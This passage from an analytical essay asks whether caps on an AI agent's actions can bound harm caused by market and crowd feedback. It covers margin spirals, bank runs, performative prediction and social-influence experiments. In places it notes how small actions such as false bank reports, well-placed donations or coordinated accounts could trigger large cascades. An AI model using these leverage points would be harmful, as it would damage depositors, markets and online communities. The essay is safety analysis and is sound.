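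An AI agent with no information about the asset's value moves the price as much as an expert placing the same order, because the dealer can't tell their orders apart. If uninformed trading falls by half, as it might in a quiet hour, *λ* doubles, and the same 100 shares move the price by two cents. A cap on the size of each order does little to limit this effect, because in this model the price change depends only on the total ordered.

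### The price multiplier

Kyle's dealer reacts to what an order might reveal, but prices can also rise when nobody suspects any news, because few holders are willing to sell. The price multiplier measures this effect as the change in an asset's total market value for each unit of money that flows into or out of it. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) argues that the multiplier is about five for the American stock market as a whole, so a dollar that flows into shares raises their total value by about five dollars. Standard theory predicts a far smaller effect, because a price rise unrelated to profits should lead many holders to sell.

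Their explanation is that many large investors follow fixed rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that funds own all the shares in a market and must keep 80 per cent of their money in shares and the rest in bonds or cash. They hold $80 million of shares and $20 million of bonds. Savers then add $1.25 million, of which the funds try to put $1 million into shares. But the only sellers are other funds with the same rule, so the money moves between them and the price rises until the shares are worth $85 million, which is 80 per cent of the new total of $106.25 million. The attempt to buy $1 million of shares has raised the market's value by $5 million. If other investors sold as the price rose, the increase would be smaller.

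A flow means that investors as a group try to move money into shares from elsewhere. It differs from a trade, because every purchase is also someone else's sale. An agent that buys in the morning and sells the same shares in the afternoon has no net flow over the day. If it puts $2,000 of new money into shares and keeps it there, a multiplier of five implies an extra $10,000 of market value, spread across the whole market. This effect grows only in proportion to the money, so a cap on the agent's total spending also limits it.

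### Forced sales

The reaction can be much larger when investors have borrowed to buy. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) describes a spiral involving margins, the part of a holding that traders must pay for with their own money. When prices fall, traders lose some of that money and have to sell, which lowers prices further. If lenders respond by demanding higher margins, traders have to sell still more.

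Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares, with $10 million of its own money and a required margin of 10 per cent. If the price falls by 2 per cent, the shares are worth $98 million and the fund's own money is down to $8 million. That supports only $80 million of shares, so the fund must sell $18 million. If each $1 million of forced sales lowers the price by 0.05 per cent, the sale causes a further loss, which forces another sale, and so on. If lenders raise the margin to 12.5 per cent after the initial fall, the $8 million supports only $64 million of shares, and the first sale is nearly twice as large.

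| | Margin stays at 10% | Margin rises to 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| First forced sale | $18.0 million | $34.0 million |
| Second forced sale | $6.5 million | $7.6 million |
| Third forced sale | $2.1 million | $1.5 million |
| All forced sales | $27.6 million | $43.4 million |
| Further fall in price | 1.4% | 2.2% |

With a constant margin, each sale is roughly a third as large as the one before, so the spiral dies out like a chain of posts with *R* below 1. If $1 million of sales instead lowers the price by 0.2 per cent, the second sale is about $26 million, which is larger than the first, and the fund sells more than $80 million of its shares before the spiral ends.

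If the fund had started with $15 million of its own money, the same 2 per cent fall would not force it to sell anything. It would still have $13 million, more than 13 per cent of its holdings, which satisfies even the higher margin. The price fall triggers forced sales only when the fund's reserves are thin. An agent with a few thousand dollars could hardly cause a 2 per cent fall in a large market by trading, but it might cause one by spreading a false report that others trade on.

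In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, lenders raise margins after a price fall if they can't tell whether it reflects bad news or a temporary shortage of buyers. If they knew the shortage was temporary, they would expect the price to recover and could lower margins instead. The spiral therefore depends partly on lenders not knowing why the price fell, and an unexplained price move or a false report adds to their uncertainty.

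### Reflexivity

*The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), by the investor George Soros, describes a broader idea that he calls reflexivity. People's beliefs about a market and the actual state of that market affect each other. For example, a share price can change the company it is supposed to measure.

One of his examples is the boom in American conglomerates in the 1960s. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year and has a million shares, which investors value at $30 each, or 30 times earnings. It issues about 167,000 new shares to buy a company that earns $500,000 a year and is priced at ten times earnings. Earnings per share rise from $1 to about $1.29, although neither business has improved. Investors who mistake this for growth may keep paying 30 times earnings or more, which makes the next purchase easier. When they stop believing in the growth, the process reverses.

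In Diamond and Dybvig's model, beliefs about withdrawals change how much the bank can pay, and the model gives the exact level of expected withdrawals at which the belief becomes self-fulfilling. Angeletos and Werning model a price that both reflects people's beliefs and shapes them. In a margin spiral, a lower price reduces how much traders can hold. In Kyle's model, by contrast, the share's value is fixed, so an order can change only what people believe that value is.

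Soros writes his general claim, reflexivity, as two functions, one from the situation to people's views and one from their views back to the situation, but he specifies neither. Without specific functions, we can't calculate how large a boom will become or when it will turn, and almost any rise and fall fits the account afterwards. He also insists that investors' understanding is always flawed, whereas people in most of these models have correct expectations, given what they know. Reflexivity is a useful reminder to look for feedback, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular post or order is safe.

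### Trades that respond to trades

Self-exciting processes, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, offer a way to measure feedback in a record of trades. A Hawkes process assumes that trades arrive at some background rate *μ* and that each trade temporarily raises the rate of further trades. The expected rate at time *t* is

*μ* + the sum of *φ*(*t* − *tᵢ*) over all earlier trades,

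where *tᵢ* is the time of an earlier trade and *φ* describes how its influence fades. The total area under *φ* is the reproduction number *R* for trades. When *R* is below 1, the long-run rate is *μ*/(1 − *R*), and a share *R* of all trades are responses to earlier ones. With a background rate of two trades a minute and an *R* of 0.8, for example, the market averages ten trades a minute, eight of them responses. Researchers estimate *μ* and *φ* from the exact times of trades, since responses come in bursts. But outside news also causes bursts, so a model that leaves the news out can mistake a common reaction to it for traders' reactions to one another.

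### Forces that slow a run or a spiral

Banks and governments can stop a run by changing what a depositor gets for waiting. If Diamond's bank refuses to pay more than 25 early withdrawals, everyone who waits is sure of $1.81, so no patient depositor has a reason to run and the bank never has to refuse anyone. This fails when the number of people with a genuine need varies, since the bank may then turn away someone who needs the money. Deposit insurance avoids that problem by guaranteeing both the early and the late payment however many people withdraw. A government can make this guarantee credible because it can raise taxes. The false newspaper story then no longer gives depositors a reason to run, even if they think others believe it.

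Charging people to withdraw early helps less. In the simplified model of Morris and Shin, a 10 per cent fee lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.39. Preventing all needless runs takes a fee of about 39 per cent, which few people would accept.

In markets, mistaken prices are limited mainly by people who trade against them. Someone who knows that a purchase was not based on new information can sell when the price rises, and this arbitrage pushes the price back towards the share's value. New capital can similarly limit a banking crisis. *Modeling the Great Recession as a Bank Panic* (Christiano, Dalgic and Li, 2022) examines models in which panics play a large part in the recession that followed the 2008 crisis. It finds that this result depends critically on the assumption that no new capital enters the banks during a run. If a cost of entry is what keeps new capital out, that cost would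 have to be implausibly large.

However, these buyers need money at the right moment. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, pointed out that arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money and that clients may withdraw it after losses, just when the bargains are best. In the margin example, the fund's managers may know that the shares it holds are too cheap, but they still have to sell them.

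## What a cap on actions can prove

An engineer who has a model of how depositors or traders respond can try to prove in advance that an AI agent will never cause more than a stated amount of harm. The proof holds for a real bank or market only to the extent that the model accurately describes the people in it. Proving that the agent stays within a cap on its actions is much easier, because it requires no model of people.

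### How a guarantee is built

The theory of learning agents usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent collects a reward at each step, and its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit *d*:

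maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*.

For the shopkeeper's trading agent, the reward could be her profit, and the cost could be either the money the agent spends or the money other people lose. If the model is small enough, a computer can find the best policy that stays within the limit and prove that it stays within it.

The limit usually applies to an average, so it can allow a rare disaster. A policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing depositors $1 million has an expected cost of $1,000, so it satisfies a limit of $1,000. Stricter versions limit the chance of a large loss or forbid some states entirely, but they rely on the same probabilities.

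If the cost is the money the agent spends, the limit is an action cap. Engineers can verify it without those probabilities, by checking the software that enforces it.

If the cost is other people's losses, the probabilities are essential. Imagine two banks that look identical from outside. Depositors at one would ignore the agent's post, while depositors at the other would all try to withdraw. The agent's actions are the same in both cases, so anything we can prove from those actions alone must be true of both banks. The smallest limit on depositors' losses that is true of both is whatever they would lose in a full run, and the cap has no effect on that. (The exception is harm that the cap itself counts, such as the shopkeeper's own spending.)

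### A cap in a system that settles down

A cap can prove more if we know something about the response. Let *x* be the amount of unusual selling in a market on a given day. Each dollar of it leads other people to sell *r* dollars the next day, and the agent can add sales of at most *c* a day:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *r* × *x*(*t*) + *a*(*t*), with *a*(*t*) between 0 and *c*.

If *x* starts at 0, it is at most *c* after one day, at most *c* + *rc* after two, and after *t* days at most

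*c*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*t* − 1)) = *c*(1 − *r*^*t*)/(1 − *r*).

When *r* is at least 0 but below 1, this never exceeds *c*/(1 − *r*), however long the agent keeps selling. The table applies this to a cap of $1,000 a day.

| *r* | Most selling possible on day 30 | Most selling possible on any day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $9,576 | $10,000 |
| 0.99 | $26,030 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $30,000 | no limit |
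| 1.1 | $164,494 | no limit |

In the first two rows, the cap does bound the outcome, and halving the cap halves the bound. But the bound applies only to the selling on any one day. The total over *n* days can approach *n* × *c*/(1 − *r*), so a guarantee about accumulated losses also needs a limit on the number of days. This is the earlier formula *n* × *c* × *G*, with *G* = 1/(1 − *r*).

*r* is hard to measure, like the *R* of a chain of posts. After a month, an *r* of 0.99 and an *r* of 1 look similar, but the cap guarantees a limit only in the first case.

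If *r* is above 1, the selling keeps growing even after the agent stops. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the agent sells that much once. At an *r* of 1.1, the selling passes $1 million a day on day 73. With a cap of $1, this happens on day 145, so making the cap a thousand times as strict delays it by only 72 days. Real selling would stop growing once people ran out of things to sell, but that point depends on what they own, not on the cap.

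People's reactions determine *r*, so it can change while the agent is running. Suppose *r* is normally 0.9 and selling has reached its limit of $10,000 a day. If frightened investors push *r* up to 1.5 for one week, selling can reach about $203,000 a day before it subsides. The proof that selling would stay below $10,000 a day was valid, but it assumed that *r* would stay at 0.9.

When a theorem's assumptions fail, its guarantee no longer holds, but its conclusion may still be true. A broken assumption therefore does not show that harm will follow. Sengupta (2026) makes this point in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* about agents that rewrite parts of themselves. Similarly, a market whose *r* is unknown may be calm, although nobody can prove that it will stay calm.

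### Close to a tipping point

The one-line system has the same *r* whether selling is light or heavy. But many of the systems in the last two sections, such as Diamond's bank, settle down after a small push and collapse once they pass a threshold.

Suppose that passing a threshold *K* causes a loss of *L*, and that the agent can push the system towards *K* by at most *c*. If all we know is that the system is somewhere below *K*, it may already be within *c* of it, and then one permitted action is enough to cause the whole loss. Lowering the cap doesn't solve this, because the system may be within reach of any cap above zero. Without knowing the system's state, only a ban on acting guarantees that the agent won't cause the loss. The cap also doesn't reduce *L*, which depends on what happens after the system passes *K*.

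A smaller cap makes the loss less likely. If *K* is 1,000 and the system is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000, an action of size 10 has a 1 per cent chance of tipping it, and an action of size 1 has a 0.1 per cent chance. If the agent acts once a day and the system's position is drawn afresh each day, the chance of tipping it within a year is 97 per cent with actions of size 10 and 31 per cent with actions of size 1. But these figures rest on an assumption about how likely the system is to be close to its threshold, which we can't learn from the cap.

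### What would restore the guarantee

One remedy is to prove a maximum gain that holds in every state the system can reach. Such a proof is most plausible where written rules determine the response. For example, a lender that knows a fund's holdings, its margin requirement and the effect of sales on prices can work out how far a round of forced selling will go. A proof is much less plausible when the response comes from a crowd or the readers of a public post.

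Another is to measure how far the system is from its threshold and adjust the cap as it moves. Suppose that the threshold is 1,000, the latest reading is 900, the reading may be wrong by 30, and other people may push the system up by 50 before the next one. The agent can then safely add anything less than

1,000 − 900 − 30 − 50 = 20.

If the next reading is 925, the result is −5 and the agent has to stop. This works only if somebody knows the threshold or a level certainly below it, and nobody knows either for Kuran's hidden thresholds.

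The third possibility is that an outside institution damps the effect. If each dollar of selling leads to another $1.10, but a central bank or other large buyer reliably absorbs 30 cents, the effective *r* falls to 0.8 and total selling stays below 5*c*. Deposit insurance goes further, because it removes depositors' reason to run. In both cases the guarantee depends not only on the agent's cap but also on an institution that acts in time and has enough money.

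### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem since 2020. If a bank predicts that a customer is at high risk of default, it may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called such predictions performative and asked what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model on data the model has influenced.

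Their main assumption, sensitivity, is that similar models lead to similar behaviour. If two models differ by some amount, the resulting data can differ by at most *ε* times that amount. They measure the difference between two sets of data by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. Retraining then converges to a single model if

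*ε* < *γ*/*β*,

where *γ* is the least amount by which the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, has to curve, and *β* limits how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which therefore has the same role as *r* in the one-line system.

For a single forecast that the bank scores by its squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, so *ε* has to be below 1. Suppose that 6 per cent of customers would default anyway and that each percentage point in the bank's forecast adds 0.4 points to the default rate, through higher interest rates. If the bank first forecasts 6 per cent, 8.4 per cent will default. If it then raises each forecast to match the last default rate, the rate rises to 9.36 per cent, then 9.74, and both forecast and defaults settle at 10.

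Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data it produces and the bank has no reason to change it. The forecast of 10 per cent is also perfectly accurate, yet four customers in every hundred default because of it. Stability means only that the model fits the data it produces, so it doesn't limit how much the model can harm the people in that data.

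Retraining can fail to converge if the loss doesn't curve enough, if its slope changes too abruptly, or if *ε* is too large. A tipping point violates the sensitivity assumption. In an example from the paper, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. An app that predicts whether a road will jam could behave this way. If it predicts that a jam is likely, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, and if it predicts that a jam is unlikely, they all take the road and it jams. An app that retrains on the latest day's data alternates between the two forecasts forever. A change in the forecast from 0.499 to 0.501 alters the outcome completely, so *ε* would have to be at least 500. A smaller change across the threshold would require an even larger *ε*, so no finite value is enough.

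A smooth response can also fail if it is steep. Suppose a published rating lowered every depositor's estimate by 0.02 in Morris and Shin's model. Near the threshold, the share who leave would rise by 38 percentage points. Because *ε* has to cover the worst case, it would have to be at least 19.

Such jumps also occur in practice. Schools in Wisconsin predict which students are at risk of not graduating and often help those below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff.

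Their own result drops the assumption about people's responses. The learner picks at random from all the models it has used so far. If its training method is "no-regret", meaning that over time its average loss is nearly as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight, this mixture is close to stable however people respond. A version of the result holds even when the response depends on the entire history of models. In the road example, the app could retrain on all past days instead of only the latest. Its forecasts would then settle near 50 per cent, and no fixed forecast would have done better on the same days, though the road would still jam on about half of them.

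Farina and Perdomo argue that this explains why common training methods don't produce runaway feedback loops, by which they mean loops where a developer keeps having to retrain. Their theorem does not rule out a bank run, which is a different kind of loop. They acknowledge that in the worst cases a stable solution can have the highest loss of any available solution once people have responded. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that the mixture can be reduced to a single stable model, but only under the older, restrictive conditions.

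A developer could aim instead for the model with the lowest loss after everyone has reacted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is much harder. The developer can check that a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but checking that it is the best requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative, which amounts to having a world model.

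Several learners can also be unstable together even when each is stable alone. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier result for several learners in a shared environment, which requires the square root of the sum of the squares of their *εβ*/*γ* values to be below 1. If each has a value of 0.5, three learners meet the condition but four do not. Mixtures don't need to meet this condition either, but again they guarantee only stability.

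### Agents that learn while people react

A forecast is a single decision, but an agent takes a series of actions, and each may change the situation it faces next. Performative reinforcement learning is the study of agents whose policy changes the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states in the Markov decision process. Early results again depended on the assumption that small changes in policy have small effects.

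*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that, even without that assumption, a mixture of policies can always become locally stable, meaning that no small adjustment would improve the agent's results in the environments its policies have produced. The method raises the probability of actions that have done well, with more weight on states the agent visits often, and it works even if the environment's response changes abruptly.

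The guarantee can be slow to take effect. Suppose an agent has 100 possible states and 10 actions, and discounts each later reward by a further 10 per cent. Its total reward can be at most 10. Mandal's formula gives about 1.15 million rounds to guarantee that the remaining gap is at most 1. Convergence may be much faster in practice, but the agent deploys a policy in every round and people react to it. The theorem doesn't limit the harm in the meantime.

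Local stability can also miss large improvements. In one of Mandal's examples, an agent has to survive a series of stages, each with two possible actions. The environment always makes the agent's preferred action risky and the other safe. With ten stages and a 20 per cent risk, no policy survives more than 35 per cent of the time. But in the environments those policies produced, the agent could have survived at least 55 per cent of the time by repeating a single action at every stage. A global version of stability compares the agent's results with those of entirely different plans, such as this one, and no mixture achieves it in this example.

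Global stability becomes possible, approximately, if people's reactions can change the probabilities only within a fixed range. The response may jump inside that range. Mandal measures its width by *ε*_P and proves that the gap falls to at most

*γε*_P/(1 − *γ*)³,

where *γ* is now the discount factor (0.9 in the example above). If *ε*_P is 0.01, this is 9 on a scale that ends at 10, which is hardly a guarantee. If *ε*_P is 0.001, it is 0.9. A bank that is almost certain to survive under one policy and almost certain to fail under another has an *ε*_P of about 1, for which the formula gives 900 and says nothing useful. Some gap is unavoidable, although Mandal's lower bounds are far smaller than this, so a better proof might narrow the difference.

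Even global stability leaves out how people would have reacted to a different plan. It measures only how that plan would have done in the environment that the agent's actual policy produced. According to Mandal, Chen and Huang (2025) and Basu and colleagues (2025) do account for people's reactions and look for the policy that is best after people respond. Both papers need extra assumptions about how smoothly the problem behaves. None of these results shows that limiting the agent's actions limits the harm that follows.

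### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers still hope to prove bounds on outcomes. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with a world model, a mathematical specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. This is the same construction as before, but the model covers far more of the world.

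The paper's argument against relying on tests alone is strong for reactive systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, that figure may no longer hold. The paper compares AI safety with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent a decade. The comparison is less encouraging for markets, because depositors may well change their behaviour when a bank publishes its reserves, whereas publishing a bridge's load limit has no effect on the steel.

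Critics of the proposal object that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's software is free of certain kinds of bugs, but not that the lander will arrive safely. Makers of self-driving cars use similar methods but can't prove that their cars won't crash. A model that predicted the effects of AI on people would also need detailed data about those people, which nobody has. Their most relevant example is misinformation. A chatbot's reply might end up in a private email, a political speech or a post that millions read, so the modeller doesn't even know whose minds to include.

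According to a published reply, the critics are attacking a stronger claim than the proposal needs. To make a DNA synthesiser safer, for instance, it would be enough to prove that the machine cannot make certain known pathogens, without simulating a human body. The proposal is also more modest than its critics suggest because Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or in some cases an estimate of one, instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

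The reply is convincing about the synthesiser, but there it supports a cap on actions. A list of sequences that the machine will not make limits the type of its actions, and engineers can check that limit without a model of how people behave. The equivalent for the shopkeeper's agent would be a proof that it never posts about banks. Such a proof might be well worth having, but it would not limit the reaction to the posts the agent does make.

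For those, the proposal's definition requires a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification. Reactions are easy to leave out of such a model and can reverse the result. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that propose improvements to themselves and use a fixed test to choose among them. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, 2.5 per cent of the changes that the test rated as improvements made the agent worse when opponents had one step to respond, and 51.7 per cent did when opponents had eight. In 51 of 90 starting points across three simulated settings, the changes that the test rated highest included none of the truly best ones. These were games with artificial opponents, so the percentages don't carry over to markets, but many of the harmful changes would have passed a proof based on the fixed test.

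Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a model should overstate the possible effects of an action when it can't be exact. This protects against surprises, but it can make the guarantee useless in a system with hidden thresholds. For example, a cautious model of a public post that mentions a bank has to include the possibility that one more withdrawal would start a run. The verifier would then have to reject the post, however small its expected effect, unless the specification accepts some probability of a run or somebody has measured how close the bank is to one.

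## Experiments on how people react to small interventions

Nobody can prove in advance how a crowd will respond to a post, but researchers can measure how people respond to small interventions. They intervene in randomly chosen cases, leave similar cases alone and compare the outcomes. Because the choice is random, the intervention must have caused any large enough difference between the two groups. Researchers have run such experiments on votes, donations, signatures and conversations. The interventions often had a clear effect, but usually a modest one, and people corrected some of the false signals they saw.

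### The same songs in eight worlds

Real charts can't tell us whether a song became a hit because of its quality or because a few early listeners happened to like it, since we see only one outcome. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had several separate groups choose among the same songs. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started at zero.

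A song's share of downloads varied more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the group that chose without seeing any download counts, so success did not depend only on quality. Popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones in all eight worlds than in that group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who saw no counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

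Nobody promoted a song in this experiment, so it doesn't measure how much a single download changes a song's final popularity. But because the worlds had the same songs and interchangeable listeners, knowing more about either would not have made the charts predictable. An agent trying to make a particular song a hit would face the same uncertainty. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where critics and advertisers are also at work. Participants in the experiment could not tell one another what they thought of the songs.

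The download counts seem to have affected people's attention more than their taste. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but had no material influence on whether they downloaded a song once they had listened to it.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then inverted the popularity ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and let 12,207 people use the site. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

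### One extra vote or donation

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a much smaller intervention than inverting an entire chart, a single vote on a comment. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a Reddit-like news site that they could not name for legal reasons. They gave some new comments one upvote and others one downvote, and left the rest alone.

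The upvote made positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised the final rating by 25 per cent on average, according to the summary in The Living Library's *Social influence bias*. The downvote led some people to downvote too, but it led more people to upvote. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that the net effect of the downvote was slightly positive and not statistically significant.

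On this site, then, an agent with one vote per comment could promote a comment but not bury one. That asymmetry may not hold elsewhere. Muchnik and his co-authors attribute it partly to a combination of two factors: users of the site generally preferred upvoting, and either kind of vote drew more people into voting. The effect of the upvote also varied by topic.

Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave people on four websites a small, arbitrary success and counted their later successes. The table uses figures that Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, quotes from the paper.

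| Website | Sample | Random help | Later success without help | Later success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects with no funding | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews that the researchers thought very helpful | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 editors from the most productive 1 per cent | An award | Fewer awards from other editors | More awards from other editors |
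| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | A dozen signatures | No significant difference | No significant difference |

One donation therefore led to about 1.4 further donations on average, and one rating to about 3.5 further ratings within two weeks. In the model of shared posts, one act leads to *R*/(1 − *R*) further acts in total, where *R* is the reproduction number. If every later donation or rating had the same effect as the first, *R* would be about 0.6 for donations and 0.8 for ratings. Both are below 1, so the chains would die out.

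Later donations probably had less effect than the first. In a separate test on Kickstarter, the researchers gave some projects nothing, some a donation of 1 per cent of the funding goal, and others four such donations from different donors. Other people then donated to 32 per cent of the projects given nothing, 74 per cent of those given one donation and 87 per cent of those given four. The difference between one donation and four was not statistically significant.

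An agent with four donations to make would do better to spread them out. On these figures, giving one donation to each of four projects would win outside support for about 1.7 projects that would otherwise get none, compared with 0.55 if all four donations went to a single project. A cap on the total number of donations allows both plans, even though the first has about three times the effect of the second.

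The interventions had the least effect on petitions. In *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated that part of the study with 400 nearly identical petitions and a wider range of initial signatures. This time more initial signatures did lead to more later ones, but the effect was small. The researchers suggest that visible counts may play only a minor part in whether collective action succeeds.

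### When a false lead lasts

After the music chart was inverted, the best songs regained their popularity, but many others did not. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover. Many people follow the majority, but some choose what they think is best. Their choices narrow the gap in popularity, which gives later people more reason to choose the better option, until it takes the lead.

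Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, worked out when a false lead can survive this process. Suppose people choose one after another between A and B, and each sees the totals so far. A is the less appealing option. Two quantities matter:

- *d* is how much more likely people are to choose B than A when the two are tied.
- *M* is how much the chance of choosing A jumps when A goes from just behind to just ahead.

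If *M* is greater than *d*, A can keep a lead permanently. For example, let *d* be 0.1 and *M* be 0.2, and suppose people care only about which option is ahead. Then 45 per cent choose A at a tie, 35 per cent when it is behind, and 55 per cent when it is ahead. If A gets ahead by 51 to 49, perhaps by luck, its lead tends to grow until it settles around 55 to 45. If *M* were only 0.05, 47.5 per cent would choose A even when it was ahead, so it would lose the lead.

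When *M* exceeds *d*, the chance that the less appealing option ends up permanently ahead is at least

2(*M* − *d*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *M*) + 2*M*],

which is about 13 per cent in this example.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked the rule against three earlier experiments with a total of 57 questions. When *M* exceeded *d*, the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run for 28 of 29 questions. When *M* did not exceed *d*, that happened for only 5 of 26. The other two questions had too little data. These results make the rule look better than it should because the researchers estimated *M* from the same data they used to test the rule. When they used separate data, the results were largely consistent, but those data were limited.

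The three experiments differed greatly in how well people corrected a false lead. In one, people answered seven questions, mostly about taste, such as which of two artworks they preferred. The experimenters gave the less attractive option a false lead of about 110 to 10, and 3,500 people then answered each question. The more attractive option won all seven times. In another experiment, Americans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues, after learning whether Democrats or Republicans had supported each one more so far. For 19 of the statements, the party less likely to support it without that information ended up supporting it more in at least one of eight separate groups.

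Participants in the political experiment knew only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a tiny lead had the same influence as a huge one. The way a website displays popularity may therefore matter as much as how many votes an agent can cast. If the site shows only which option is ahead, an agent's single vote could have the most effect near a tie, where it might change which option is shown as ahead.

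### A committed minority

A habit that everyone already shares is harder to overturn. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on one name. The researchers then added a few people who always used a different name to try to get the group to adopt it.

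In five groups, this committed minority made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name. In the other five, the minority made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most of the group switched to the new name in all five. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single person, and only the larger one succeeded.

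That person had an enormous effect, but only because several others had been repeating the new name round after round, and would have achieved almost nothing alone. As with complex contagion, a cap on each account's posts therefore works much better against a single agent than against an operator with enough accounts to make up a quarter of a small forum. Centola and colleagues raise the possibility that governments and organisations will plant people in online groups for this purpose.

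The threshold can differ from 25 per cent. In the researchers' model, people choose the name that has worked best in their recent encounters, and the shorter their memories, the smaller the minority needed. Participants also had no attachment to the original name, whereas people often care deeply about a moral or political norm. The model suggests that such attachment raises the threshold only slightly, but the experiment didn't test this. With only ten groups, the experiment is better evidence that a threshold exists than that it is exactly 25 per cent.

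### False stories about a bank

Economists have also tested Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs in the laboratory. Volunteers play depositors who choose whether to withdraw or wait, and they receive real money that depends on what the others do. Some groups run on the bank and others don't, even though the bank's investments are sound. Runs are more common when waiting pays only if nearly everyone waits, and volunteers who see others withdraw are more likely to withdraw themselves. But the sums are small and the volunteers know the rules of the game, so these experiments give no reliable estimate of how often real depositors would run.

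In 2025 two firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper Communications, surveyed real bank customers. They used AI to create false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), and showed them to 500 UK residents. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6 per cent said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 per cent somewhat likely. Roughly 80 per cent said they were likely to share what they had seen.

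The firms estimated that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million of deposits. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports that they based this on average deposits and the cost of social media adverts. Other published figures suggest how they calculated it. The firms projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to move their money, two-thirds of the 608 who would say they were likely to. They put the deposits moved at about £3 million, or £7,400 per person, and at £10 million once people shared the posts. If these totals refer to the same 1,000 adverts, the estimate implies that the adverts cost £100. Then £10 would buy 100 adverts, which would lead about 40 people to move £7,400 each, about £300,000 in total, and sharing would raise that to £1 million.

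The weakest step is inferring what people would do from what they said they would do. Moving your money takes more effort than telling a researcher you would, and a worried customer can first call the bank, check the news or wait for a denial. The researchers also showed respondents the false stories, whereas many people scroll past an advert without reading it. What people say about sharing a post is just as uncertain a guide to what they would do.

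Modest corrections to these assumptions greatly reduce the estimate. If only one person in 20 reads the advert, and only one in ten of the readers whom the firms expected to move their money does so, the £1 million falls to £5,000. That would still be 500 times the cost of the adverts, so the danger remains, but we can't tell from the survey which figure is closer to the truth. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the scenario as a hazard rather than an incident, because no run occurred.

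The calculation also leaves out depositors who would withdraw their money only because they expect others to. The true figure could therefore be higher than the estimate for a bank already close to its threshold, but it is probably far lower for most other banks.

### What one conversation does

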